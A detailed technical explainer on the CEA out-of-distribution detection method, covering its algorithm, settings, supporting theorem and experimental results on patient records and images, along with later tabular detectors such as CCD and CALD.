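With activations of (0.5, 1.2, 9.0) and a cutoff of 2, subtracting the cutoff gives (−1.5, −0.8, 7.0). Replacing the negative values with 0 gives (0, 0, 7.0), so g = 7. If the middle activation were 6.0 instead of 1.2, the result would be (0, 4.0, 7.0), and g would be √65, or about 8.1.

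The idea of looking for large activations comes from ReAct. Sun and colleagues, who developed it, suspected that batch normalisation was one cause of these activations, because the mean and variance it stores during training may not suit unfamiliar images. When they recomputed these values from a batch of unfamiliar images, the activations looked like those on familiar images. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had distinctive activations on unfamiliar images, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

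### The algorithm

A developer computes τ and λ once, from a validation set of familiar inputs. For each new input, the detector then does the following:

1. Run the network and keep both the penultimate activations and the logits.
2. Compute the original novelty score f from them.
3. Subtract τ from every activation and replace negative results with 0.
4. Take the ℓ2 norm of the resulting list, which gives g.
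5. Return f + λg as the new novelty score.

The network's weights don't change, so its predictions, accuracy and calibration stay the same. The detector does one extra subtraction and one extra squaring per unit, and stores two more numbers.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tried a version that covers every hidden layer, dividing each layer's g by its number of units and adding up the results. It did worse for every detector on one of their two test datasets and better for many detectors on the other, so they kept the simpler version.

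### Choosing the cutoff

To set τ, the developer collects all the penultimate-layer activations on the validation set, takes a high percentile and multiplies it by 1.1. Azizmalayeri and colleagues use the 99.9th percentile for tabular data and the 99.999th for images.

A percentile of the activations in the validation set is more stable than the largest activation. A single bad record could make the largest activation enormous, and g would then stay at zero even for badly overconfident cases. With 1,000 patients and 100 units, there are 100,000 activations, and the 99.9th percentile is roughly the 100th largest. A mistyped record that produces a few huge activations barely changes it.

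The percentile is computed over individual activations, not patients. In a network with 100 units, one activation in 1,000 exceeds the 99.9th percentile, an average of one for every ten patients, so up to 10% of familiar patients could have an activation above it. Multiplying the percentile by 1.1 reduces that share by an amount that depends on the network. An image network might have 512 penultimate units, in which case about one activation for every two images would exceed the 99.9th percentile, compared with one for every 195 images at the 99.999th. This is a plausible reason for the stricter setting on images.

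All units share the same τ, so g is insensitive to some changes. Suppose one unit never exceeds 0.5 on familiar data, while others regularly approach 2. If the first unit outputs 1.9, nearly four times its usual maximum, g is still zero. The Mahalanobis score would reflect this change.

### Choosing the weight

The formula for the weight is

λ = γ · |Σ f(x) / Σ g(x)|

with both sums taken over the validation set. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set γ to 1, which makes the average of λg on familiar data equal to the size of the average f. Neither τ nor λ requires any unfamiliar data. A varied collection of OOD examples could improve both settings, but developers often don't have one that covers what the model will meet in practice.

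Suppose f is minus the confidence, so that less confident predictions get higher scores. If f averages −0.90 on the validation set and g averages 0.003, then λ = 0.90 / 0.003 = 300. The averages of f and λg now have the same size, but f is near −0.90 for every patient, whereas g is zero for almost everyone. If only 1% of patients have a nonzero g, their g averages 0.3, so the method adds about 300 × 0.3 = 90 to their scores.

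The weight λ also changes when a constant is added to f, even though the constant doesn't affect how f ranks inputs. For example, using one minus the confidence instead of minus the confidence changes the average of f here from −0.90 to 0.10, which lowers λ from 300 to 33. ViM's average score on familiar data is close to zero by design, so its λ is smaller than the spread of its scores would suggest. Setting λ to the standard deviation of f divided by the average of g would avoid this dependence, because adding a constant to f doesn't change its standard deviation.

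A more serious problem is that λ is undefined when no validation activation exceeds τ, because the sum of g is then zero. This can easily happen if the activations have few extreme values. In the made-up network from the previous section, familiar activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5 around means of 4 and 1. The 99.9th percentile is about 5.4, so τ is about 6.0. A validation set of 1,000 inputs would contain no activation above 6.0 roughly nine times out of ten. Real networks may have more extreme values, but anyone implementing the method needs a fallback, such as a fixed λ. The formula is also unstable when only one or two activations exceed τ, because λ then depends almost entirely on how far they exceed it.

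### Does the method work as a trigger?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues considered using g as a trigger, so that f would matter only when g had not raised an alarm. They preferred a sum because a trigger needs an extra setting for when g raises the alarm. With the weights their formula tends to produce, however, the sum behaves much like a trigger.

In the example with λ = 300, the record with activations (0.5, 1.2, 9.0) has 2,100 added to its score, and even a g of 0.5 adds 150. With two classes, f only ranges from −1 to −0.5, so a g of 0.0017 is enough to give any input a higher score than every input without extreme activations. A single activation of 2.0017 produces that g.

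The effect on decisions depends on how many familiar inputs exceed τ. Suppose the operator sets β to accept 95% of familiar inputs:

- If 1% of familiar inputs have a g above 0.0017, β lies within the ordinary range of f. The detector flags every input with a g above 0.0017, and it also flags inputs with low confidence.
- If 8% of familiar inputs have a g above 0.0017, β lies among their scores. The detector then accepts every input without extreme activations, however low its confidence, and f has almost no influence.

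An operator can check which case applies by counting the validation inputs with a nonzero g.

One of the published tests supports the comparison with a trigger. Replacing the ℓ2 norm with a count of the units above τ hardly changed the AUROC (88.2 instead of 88.4 for softmax confidence on eICU). However, the altered records in this test had one variable multiplied by 1,000, so most of them probably produced activations far above τ. The size of the excess might matter more for smaller errors.

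The sum still has one advantage over a plain trigger because it ranks the inputs that exceed τ. A familiar patient with an activation of 2.1 scores much lower than a corrupted record with an activation of 900. An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise β and still catch the corrupted record.

The possible harm to the AUROC is also limited. Adding λg can reverse a correctly ordered pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar input only if the familiar input has a nonzero g. If 1% of familiar inputs do, the method can reverse at most 1% of the pairs, so the AUROC can fall by at most one percentage point. The improvement has no similar limit, because every unfamiliar input might have a large g.

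### Adding compared with capping

ReAct and CEA start from the same observation about large activations but use it differently. With a cap of 2, ReAct changes (0.5, 1.2, 9.0) to (0.5, 1.2, 2.0) and computes the score from the capped values. Activations of 9 and 9,000 both become 2, the same as an ordinary strong activation. Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that this discards useful information, since the excess over the cap is evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

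The table below shows the difference on the made-up network, using a cap of 5 for ReAct, τ = 6 for CEA and energy as the original score. It sets λ to 2, far below what the formula would usually give.

| Activations | Energy | Energy after capping | g | Energy + 2g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 1, 1), familiar | −8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| (40, 0, 1, 1) | −40 | −5.0 | 34 | 28 |
| (40, 40, 10, 10) | −80 | −10.7 | 48.4 | 16.8 |
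| (5, 5, 5, 5) | −10.7 | −10.7 | 0 | −10.7 |

The threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is about −6.8 in each case. Both methods catch (40, 0, 1, 1), but only CEA catches (40, 40, 10, 10). Both miss (5, 5, 5, 5), whose activations are each ordinary but never occur together in familiar data.

The two methods also act on different activations. ReAct's usual cap changes a tenth of all activations on familiar inputs, so it can correct for moderately high ones. CEA responds only to activations above τ, which is much higher than ReAct's cap. A developer can therefore combine them by using ReAct's score as f, but must compute g from the original activations because no activation would exceed τ after capping.

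Xu, Lian and colleagues derived a formula for the best reshaping of activations, and it gives some support to adding a penalty. The formula sets no limit on how far to lower a value that occurs only in unfamiliar data, whereas a cap never lowers an activation below the cap. This doesn't prove that the CEA penalty is the best one, because the formula depends on how common each value is, not on how far it exceeds a cutoff.

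Catalyst multiplies the original score by a factor, whereas CEA adds a term. In the version by Hassan and colleagues that uses channel means, the factor is the sum of the capped activations. With a cap of 5, the factor is 10 for the typical familiar input and 20 for (40, 40, 10, 10). Their energy scores become −80 and −1,600, so the oversized input looks even more familiar than before. Multiplying by a positive factor can strengthen a score that is already in the right direction, but it can't change the score's sign.

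The added term corrects the energy score only if λ is large enough. As activations grow, energy falls while g rises, and with λ = 1 the input (40, 40, 10, 10) would still score −31.6 and be classed as familiar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues leave open which properties of g would guarantee that overconfidence disappears, but for energy one sufficient condition is simple to derive. If activations can't be negative and λ exceeds the length of the longest row of weights in the last layer, the combined score rises without limit as g does. This is because a logit can grow no faster than the length of its row times the length of h, and the length of h exceeds g by at most a fixed amount. In the made-up network each row has a length of √2, or about 1.41, so λ = 2 is enough.

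### Why overconfidence requires large activations

Azizmalayeri and colleagues justify their use of the penultimate layer with a theorem. It assumes that the last layer is linear, so the logits are Wh + b. If the probability of some class tends to 1 as one input variable grows without limit, then at least one penultimate activation also grows without limit.

The proof starts from the softmax formula. If every logit approached a finite value, every exponential would approach a positive number. Their sum would then remain larger than any one of them, so the probability would stay below 1. For the probability to approach 1, at least one logit must therefore be infinite in the limit. Each logit is a weighted sum of finitely many activations plus an offset. The weights and offsets are fixed, so a logit can become infinite only if an activation does.

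This proof assumes that each logit approaches a limit, but a direct bound gives the same conclusion without that assumption. Suppose there are two classes with equal offsets, and their weights differ by 1 on each of three units. If activations stay between 0 and 2, the gap between the logits can't exceed 6, so the confidence can't exceed about 0.9975. The same calculation gives a ceiling below 1 for any fixed set of weights and any limit on the activations.

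Neither argument depends on ReLUs or on how the input changes. The conclusion holds for any network with a linear last layer, whether the change multiplies a variable, brightens an image or alters an image to mislead the network.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof allows the infinite logit to be minus infinity. The paper's lemma ends with "plus or minus" infinity, but the theorem mentions only plus infinity. Ulmer and Cinà, whose work the method builds on, also describe logits that run to infinity in either direction.

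This matters if activations can be negative. Suppose one class always has a logit of 0 and the other's logit equals a single activation h. When h = −10, the confidence in the first class is 0.99995, and it tends to 1 as h falls further. But g stays at 0 because h never exceeds τ. A second cutoff for unusually low activations would fix this.

A ReLU just before the last layer also removes the problem, since its output can't be negative. The experiments on tabular data use three networks with a ReLU in this position: a plain ReLU classifier, and a ResNet and a Transformer from *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021). The theorem is therefore correct as stated for these networks, although it needs the extra condition in general.

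Another limitation is that the theorem describes what happens as a variable goes to infinity, but a deployed system receives finite inputs. A confidence of 0.9999 requires a logit gap of only 9.2. If the two classes' weights for one unit differ by 5, an activation of 1.84 on that unit produces this gap. With τ = 2, g is zero and CEA leaves the score unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often dangerous overconfidence occurs with activations above τ.

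The theorem also doesn't show the converse, that large activations imply overconfidence. In the earlier example with logits 2u + w and 2u − w, if u is a penultimate activation, g grows without limit as u increases, but the confidence stays at 0.73 for w = 0.5. So g measures extreme activations in general, and overconfidence is only one possible result of them. Flagging an input with a large u is still sensible, because its activations are far outside the familiar range.

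Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up. At least one penultimate activation must therefore grow without limit, and g grows with it.

In such a network, g also never falls once the input has entered its last polytope. Every activation changes linearly there, and a ReLU's output can't decrease linearly forever because it can't be negative. Closer to the training data, units can switch off as the input grows, so g may fall. The requirement that g rise with the size of an error therefore holds far from the data but not necessarily near it.

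### Bounded features and the tabular Transformer

The theorem also implies that a network's confidence can't tend to 1 if its penultimate activations can't grow without limit. This may explain why the tabular Transformer suffers less from overconfidence than the ResNet and the plain ReLU classifier.

The Transformer of Gorishniy and colleagues, FT-Transformer, first turns every variable into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a numerical variable, it multiplies a learned list of weights by the variable's value and adds a learned list of offsets. A value 1,000 times too large therefore produces an embedding nearly 1,000 times too large. Attention layers then combine the embeddings with an extra list, the classification token, which gathers the information for the prediction. If t is the final state of this token, the prediction is

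Linear(ReLU(LayerNorm(t)))

The final features therefore pass through layer normalisation. Values can still grow earlier in the network, because skip connections carry them unnormalised around each attention layer. Gorishniy and colleagues also removed the first normalisation from the first layer because it hurt performance. But every path to the prediction passes through the final normalisation, which stops the growth.

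Layer normalisation gives the default network's 192 features a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their squares add up to at most 192. The length of the feature vector is therefore at most √192, about 13.9, before the learned scale and shift. If the difference between two classes' weight rows has length 0.5 and their offsets are equal, the logit gap can't exceed 6.9, which limits the confidence to 0.999. If that length is 1, the limit is 0.999999. The confidence never tends to 1, but it can still be much too high.

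The ResNet's final steps are almost the same, except that it uses batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. If a feature has a stored mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 1,000 becomes 497.5 and passes through the ReLU unchanged. These features can therefore grow without limit.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues explain the Transformer's behaviour differently, pointing out that its activation functions and attention mechanism violate the assumption that the network consists of affine pieces. *Unmasking the Chameleons* also credits attention, on the grounds that it lets the model take account of relationships between variables. Neither explanation is enough by itself. Violating the assumption means the proof of rising confidence no longer applies, but it doesn't prove that confidence stays bounded, whereas layer normalisation does provide a bound.

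Experiments by Ziomek and colleagues also suggest that normalisation makes outputs level off. They trained small ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, repeating each run with five random starts. Without layer normalisation, the outputs continued in a straight line outside the training range. With it, they soon levelled off, and the position of the normalisation made little difference. These networks had no attention, so outputs can level off without it. But the networks predicted numbers rather than classes, so a more direct test would be to add layer normalisation to the tabular ResNet's final steps and check whether its overconfidence disappears.

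Layer normalisation also limits what CEA can add. If a corrupted record makes every entry of t 100 times too large, the normalised features and g hardly change. The confidence doesn't rise, but the penultimate layer no longer contains evidence of how large the entries were, so a detector would have to use values from before the final normalisation.

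## What the experiments on capturing extreme activations found

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested capturing extreme activations (CEA) by adding its term to 16 post-hoc detectors and comparing each detector's AUROC with and without it. The gains were often very large when the unfamiliar inputs were made by multiplying one variable, but mostly close to zero when they were ordinary images from other datasets.

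### How the tests worked

The tests on tables used five datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Size | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Death in hospital | 54,826 patients | 10, 100, 1,000 |
| MIMIC-IV | Death in hospital | 18,180 patients | 10, 100, 1,000 |
| Diabetic Retinopathy Debrecen | Signs of eye disease | 1,151 examinations | 10, 100, 1,000 |
| Dry Bean | Variety of bean (seven classes) | 13,611 beans | 2, 3, 4 |
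| Wine Quality | Red or white | 4,898 wines | 2, 3, 4 |

The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and then made unfamiliar inputs by multiplying one variable in familiar records by a factor. They repeated this with 50 variables, or with every variable if a dataset had fewer, and averaged the results over three training runs. Smaller factors were enough for the beans and wine datasets because the networks trained on them became overconfident sooner.

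The basic classifier was a fully connected ReLU network, the kind that Ulmer and Cinà's theorem covers. The team also tried the tabular ResNet and Transformer on two of the datasets, and used eICU and MIMIC-IV as unfamiliar data for each other. For images, they trained a ReLU network and a 32-layer ResNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the main experiments, they set the cutoff and the weight by fixed rules using only familiar data, so the gains don't come from tuning on the unfamiliar inputs.

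### Records with one multiplied variable

The table gives AUROC on eICU first without CEA and then with it, or a single figure where CEA made no difference. The Gram detector checks whether the correlations between activations stay within the range seen in training.

| Detector | ResNet, ×10 | ResNet, ×100 | ResNet, ×1,000 | Transformer, ×10 | Transformer, ×100 | Transformer, ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
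| Softmax confidence | 47.9 / 69.5 | 30.6 / 87.3 | 13.2 / 93.6 | 51.7 / 52.5 | 56.1 / 58.3 | 71.7 / 73.5 |
| Energy | 46.4 / 69.2 | 28.6 / 87.1 | 13.2 / 93.6 | 51.6 / 52.3 | 56.1 / 57.9 | 71.4 / 73.0 |
| ReAct | 61.6 / 70.3 | 71.8 / 88.0 | 76.1 / 93.6 | 51.9 / 52.5 | 56.6 / 58.3 | 72.0 / 73.7 |
| KNN | 72.0 / 74.7 | 86.8 / 90.5 | 89.5 / 93.3 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.8 / 77.6 | 91.7 / 91.8 | 93.6 | 63.3 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
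| Gram | 35.4 / 55.0 | 16.0 / 44.8 | 6.8 / 24.0 | 50.8 / 51.7 | 54.4 / 57.0 | 68.3 / 69.9 |

With the ResNet, softmax confidence alone gets worse at detection as the error grows, but with CEA it improves, as a detector should. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that CEA improved softmax confidence by an average of 45.6% over all five datasets, apparently meaning percentage points of AUROC.

At a factor of 1,000, softmax confidence, energy and ReAct all end at an AUROC of 93.6, although they started far apart. This would be expected if the CEA term determines nearly all the comparisons by itself. The scores probably share this ceiling because multiplying a zero leaves it unchanged, and an unchanged record can't be told apart from a familiar one. If the multiplication left 13% of the records unchanged and the detector detected all the others, the AUROC would be 0.87 × 100 + 0.13 × 50, or 93.5.

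CEA helps less with a tenfold error. It raises the score of softmax confidence to 69.5, but the Mahalanobis detector scores 77.8 without CEA. Someone who is mainly worried about errors of this size would do better to switch to the Mahalanobis detector than to add CEA to softmax confidence.

With the Transformer, CEA improves on softmax confidence by only one or two points. Layer normalisation just before the last layer limits the size of the final features, which leaves little for CEA to measure. With softmax confidence alone, the Transformer does better than the ResNet at every factor, but with CEA the ResNet does better by 17 to 29 points. The architecture that best avoids overconfidence is therefore not always the one whose unfamiliar inputs are easiest to detect.

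Gram is an exception to the general improvement. Even with CEA, it gets worse as the factor grows and ends at 24.0, far below random guessing. Its own score probably moves in the wrong direction faster than the term CEA adds can correct.

### One intensive-care database against another

When each database served as unfamiliar data for networks trained on the other, CEA raised the AUROC of softmax confidence by an average of 41.1%, which again appears to mean percentage points. All 16 detectors scored above 50 with CEA. The gains were larger for networks trained on MIMIC-IV.

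The team's earlier benchmark, *Unmasking the Chameleons*, shows how much room there was for improvement. When a plain fully connected network was trained on MIMIC-IV, its softmax confidence detected eICU patients with an AUROC of only 13.4, because confidence was usually higher for eICU patients than for MIMIC-IV patients. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 51.2. But the Mahalanobis detector already reached 98.9 and 84.3 on these tasks, and a principal-components model, fitted to the records without any classifier, reached 99.8 and 96.7.

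Scores that high suggest the databases differ in obvious ways, some of which may have little to do with the patients. The two databases went through different software pipelines, and the inputs include the number of times staff recorded each reading, which depends on local habits. Detecting that a record comes from the other database also doesn't show that the prediction for it is wrong. The Boston network described earlier still ranked most pairs of eICU patients correctly, although it used the last 48 hours of each stay. A detector that flagged every eICU patient would have discarded those useful predictions.

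Subtler differences between patients are much harder to detect. *Unmasking the Chameleons* tested whether detectors could recognise younger patients using networks trained only on eICU patients over 70. No detector had an AUROC above 51.7 with any network, and the best result for the same task on MIMIC-IV was 57.0. Softmax confidence was better at telling heart-surgery patients from those in other units, with an AUROC of 77.6 on the Transformer. Ulmer and colleagues had also found that almost all techniques failed on realistic patient groups. The CEA experiments on tabular data don't include groups like these. A 60-year-old's readings mostly lie well within the range of an older patient's, so they are unlikely to produce activations beyond the cutoff, and CEA would probably leave the scores nearly unchanged.

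### Images

The image tests used three kinds of unfamiliar input. Some were familiar images scaled by a factor of 10. Others were adversarial images, which the researchers made by adjusting familiar ones in 20 steps to increase the classifier's error, changing no pixel by more than about an eighth of its range. The rest came from other datasets, such as house numbers and clothing. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence without and with CEA:

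| Training data and network | Scaled | Adversarial | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU network | 46.3 / 63.2 | 26.1 / 73.1 | 77.5 / 89.9 |
| MNIST, ResNet-32 | 52.5 / 54.3 | 59.7 / 97.3 | 98.3 / 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU network | 14.3 / 90.0 | 11.0 / 39.0 | 57.3 / 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 88.0 / 99.3 | 0.2 / 74.4 | 88.4 / 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU network | 8.0 / 84.7 | 11.1 / 31.7 | 49.7 / 50.9 |
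| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 29.0 / 97.6 | 2.0 / 91.5 | 75.0 / 75.1 |

The last column matters most for ordinary use, and the gains there are very small. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the result for softmax confidence rose from 88.4 to 88.7, and the result for energy stayed at 90.4. The only large gain was for the simplest network on handwritten digits.

The gains were largest on adversarial images, but the attack in these experiments aimed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about CEA could also keep every activation below the cutoff. Such an attack might well succeed, because a network can be very confident without any activation above the cutoff.

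Unfamiliar photographs may produce less unusual activations by the penultimate layer. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) recorded the largest activation in each layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs of house numbers produced very different values from familiar images in the early layers, but more similar values in later layers. This fits the small gains on real images, since CEA uses only the penultimate layer. A version that uses every layer might do better, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested that version only on patient and eye-disease data.

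Activations below CEA's cutoff can still carry useful evidence, as the ImageNet results that Hassan and colleagues reported for Catalyst show.

### Which detectors gain and which lose

CEA improves detectors that use the network's outputs far more than it improves detectors that measure distances between activations. The Mahalanobis detector already gives high novelty scores to inputs with extreme activations, so CEA adds little. The same is true of SHE, which compares an input's activations with one stored pattern for each class.

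Despite this, Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue against using the Mahalanobis detector instead of CEA, because distance-based detectors can fail badly in other settings. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 31.1 on images from other datasets, against 88.7 for softmax confidence with CEA. Their objection is fair for this detector but weaker for distance-based detectors in general, because KNN, which also uses distances, reached 86.9 on the same images.

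The published paper's tables show about a dozen small losses with CEA, all for Mahalanobis and SHE, so the abstract's claim that CEA "does not damage performance in any scenario" is too strong. The largest losses are 0.4 points on MNIST, where Mahalanobis fell from 98.5 to 98.1 on adversarial images and SHE from 86.3 to 85.9 on other datasets. Losses this small hardly matter. All these results are AUROCs, which average over every possible threshold, so they don't show how many unfamiliar inputs CEA would let through at the threshold an operator sets.

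CEA's results on scaled CIFAR-10 images with the ReLU network are hard to explain. It raised detection performance from 20.2 to 94.0 with the maximum-logit score, but only from 3.9 to 4.4 with the energy score. With ten classes, the two scores differ by at most 2.3 on any input, so on a single network the CEA term should have a similar weight for both and give similar results. The two results may come from different training runs, or the weight may have been unstable because few validation activations exceeded the cutoff. A developer should check that the CEA term is large enough to affect detection before relying on it.

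### Does varied training data reduce overconfidence?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that varied training data makes a network less overconfident, leaving less for CEA to correct. They note that eICU covers many hospitals while MIMIC-IV covers one, and that the gain from CEA was smaller on eICU. But eICU also has three times as many patients, and swapping the two databases changes the unfamiliar data as well as the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of varied training data.

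They make the same argument about CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, but the results support it poorly. With the ResNet, CEA added 0.1 points on other datasets for CIFAR-100 and 0.3 for CIFAR-10, so there was almost nothing to correct in either case. On scaled images, the network trained on CIFAR-100 was more overconfident, with an AUROC of 29.0 against 88.0 for the one trained on CIFAR-10. *Unmasking the Chameleons* also found that the variety in eICU did not prevent overconfidence on multiplied variables. Variety may help with some natural differences between datasets, but these results give no evidence that it protects against scaling errors.

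### LogitNorm and the choice of settings

CEA can be combined with LogitNorm, a training method that discourages overconfidence by holding the length of the logit vector constant. On eICU, LogitNorm alone worked in part. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 55.0, 61.7 and 64.6 at the three factors, so larger errors became easier to detect instead of harder. Adding CEA raised these to 67.3, 82.7 and 89.9. On the eye-disease data, the AUROC of softmax confidence with LogitNorm alone was still worse than guessing, at 35.2, 32.6 and 31.7, and adding CEA raised it to 65.0, 85.7 and 90.0.

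The researchers also varied CEA's settings on the eye-disease data. Most detectors improved over a wide range of values. Setting the cutoff at a higher percentile made CEA less likely to harm the original detector, but CEA then missed some overconfident cases. When the cutoff was safely above the familiar activations, a larger weight improved detection, while a very small one made CEA ineffective. The researchers advise against a large weight unless the cutoff has been set carefully, because a large weight would give a very high novelty score to every familiar input above the cutoff.

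Adding up the excesses over the cutoff worked about as well as taking their ℓ2 norm, and using the penultimate layer alone did better than using every layer, on average over eICU and the eye-disease data. All the checks used data with variables multiplied by a factor, and the comparisons of norms and layers used only the largest factor, so they don't show which settings suit milder changes.

### Better calibration, same blind spot

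The 16 detectors include one that applies temperature scaling before reading the softmax confidence. It provides a direct test of whether correcting confidence on familiar data also helps to detect unfamiliar data. The table gives results for the ResNets before and after temperature scaling, with a factor of 1,000 for eICU and 10 for the images:

| Training data | ECE (%) | AUROC, scaled inputs |
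|---|---|---|
| eICU | 1.81 / 1.17 | 13.2 / 13.2 |
| MNIST | 0.38 / 0.31 | 52.5 / 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.47 / 1.28 | 88.0 / 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.33 / 4.39 | 29.0 / 34.1 |

On eICU, calibration improved and detection did not change at all. This has to happen with two classes. Let d be the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one. After temperature scaling, the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

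This confidence rises with the gap d for every positive temperature T, so a patient with a larger gap than another gets the higher confidence at any temperature. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the temperature can't change it. If a network is more confident about corrupted records than about real ones, temperature scaling can't correct that, even if it calibrates the network well on real records.

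In practice, temperature scaling can change the figures slightly. *Unmasking the Chameleons* reports 14.2 before scaling and 14.0 after it for one network on eICU. The likely cause is rounding. When the gap between logits is very large, the computer stores the confidence as exactly 1, which creates ties that a higher temperature can break.

With three or more classes the order can change, because the confidence depends on the gaps to all the other logits. Suppose one input has logits of (4, 0, 0) and another has (10, 6.8, 0):

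| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.787 |
| (10, 6.8, 0) | 0.961 | 0.827 |

Raising the softmax temperature gives more weight to classes whose logits are far below the highest. The input with two equally scored runner-up classes loses more confidence than the input with one close runner-up, and goes from being the more confident of the two to the less confident. Such reversals can help or harm detection, depending on the data.

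Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that temperature scaling improved on plain softmax confidence by at most 1% in all their experiments. This agrees with the results for patient data that they cite, but not with their image tables. On scaled CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose from 14.3 to 19.3 with the ReLU network and from 88.0 to 93.1 with the ResNet. Temperature scaling also sometimes made detection worse. The MNIST ResNet's AUROC fell from 98.3 to 94.8 on images from other datasets and from 59.7 to 6.0 on adversarial images.

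The drop from 59.7 to 6.0 is surprising because temperature scaling changed the ECE only from 0.38% to 0.31%. Broken ties could explain it, or the two figures could come from different training runs, which would also make the five-point gains less certain. Under either explanation, calibration is still not a remedy. A score of 19.3 is far worse than guessing, while CEA raised the score of the uncalibrated confidence on the same images to 90.0. On photographs from other datasets, the CIFAR-10 ResNet scored 88.4 before temperature scaling and 88.3 after, even though its ECE fell by more than two thirds.

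### How realistic is a multiplied variable?

Unit errors and misplaced decimal points can multiply values. Normal body temperature is 37 in Celsius and 98.6 in Fahrenheit, which is 2.7 times as large. A glucose reading is 18 times as large in milligrams per decilitre as in millimoles per litre, and inspired oxygen is 100 times as large as a percentage as it is as a fraction. All three readings are among the eICU inputs, so factors of 10 and 100 correspond to realistic errors, while a factor of 1,000 is better seen as a stress test. The smallest factor tested on patient data, 10, is too large to represent some common errors.

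Real errors also affect more than one number. For each variable, such as heart rate, the eICU network receives six summaries, including the mean, minimum, maximum and number of readings, for each of seven stretches of the stay. With 14 variables, that makes 588 numbers, and the test multiplies only one of them. It might multiply the lowest heart rate by 10 and leave the highest unchanged, so that the patient's minimum exceeds the maximum. No unit error does this, because if a monitor reported every pressure in the wrong unit, the means, minimums, maximums and standard deviations would all change together, in every stretch.

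It is unclear whether this makes the tests too easy or too hard. A real error would change dozens of inputs and might produce more extreme activations. But the input values would still be consistent with one another, so a detector that looks for unusual combinations would find fewer of them.

Simpler checks can find many of the same errors. A fixed limit on each variable would catch an impossible heart rate of 800 before the network ran, but the 16 detectors do not include such a check. The nearest comparison is the local outlier factor in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, which uses only the inputs. It compares how crowded the records are around a patient with how crowded they are around that patient's nearest neighbours. In nearly the same eICU test, it scored 84.4, 89.4 and 90.5 at factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. For tenfold errors, the best detector with CEA on the ResNet scored only 77.6. For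 thousandfold errors, CEA was slightly ahead, though the two papers sampled different variables.

CEA is therefore most useful where a team already relies on softmax confidence or energy and wants to keep gross errors from looking like very safe cases. It adds almost no overhead, but the experiments give less reason to choose it over a separate check on the inputs.

### Detectors for tables in 2026

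No one outside the original team appears to have published a test of CEA, although its code is public. Two large comparisons of detectors on tabular data, both from November 2026, do not include it.

Both study tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. Developers pretrain these networks on a very large number of synthetic tables. A user then supplies a labelled table as context, and the network predicts the labels of new rows without updating its weights.

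Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, asked whether detectors can recognise a new class without also rejecting known classes from new sources. A source might be a seller in an online market or a person in a medical study. They held out one class from each of 14 tables and drew all the test rows from new sources. They also repeated the test with familiar rows from a random split, in which most sources already appear in the context. The AUROC values with TabPFN were:

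| Detector | Random split | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.6 | 56.6 |
| Energy | 67.7 | 58.0 |
| KNN on the input columns | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Mahalanobis on the network's features | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Context-calibrated detection (CCD) | 86.5 | 81.8 |

Random splits make nearly every detector look better than it would be in use. In one table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 on known classes from familiar people, 0.51 on known classes from new people, and 0.76 on the unknown class. Ranking by confidence therefore tended to mark known classes from new people as less familiar than the unknown class.

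Wu and colleagues propose CCD, which removes some sources from the context and scores their rows against the rest. These scores show how known classes look when their source is new, without using any unfamiliar classes. CCD then measures three distances and the confidence against this reference and adds up the results. Its FPR95 is still 50.3%, so it accepts about half of the unknown-class rows when it accepts 95% of the known-class ones.

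These models can still be overconfident far from the data. On three tables, TabPFN was more confident about rows further from the context, and the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to between 13 and 23. These models differ greatly from the plain ReLU classifiers in the CEA experiments, so it isn't known whether their overconfidence also comes with extreme activations.

The definition of success has also changed. Wu and colleagues want a detector to accept a known class from a new source. By that standard, if a network predicts death or survival, flagging patients from another hospital would be a false alarm, whereas the CEA experiments counted flagging patients from the other database as a success.

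Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, judged detectors by whether their alarms corresponded to losses in accuracy. They monitored batches of 128 rows in 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. KNN flagged at least 95% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. But on census data it also flagged every batch, even though the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. Like KNN, several other detectors did well on harmful shifts because they reacted to almost any change.

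Their own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay right on a small set of labelled familiar rows while contradicting its own predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar, so the error on the labelled rows falls further instead of staying high as it does with a familiar batch. An unusually low error therefore triggers the alarm.

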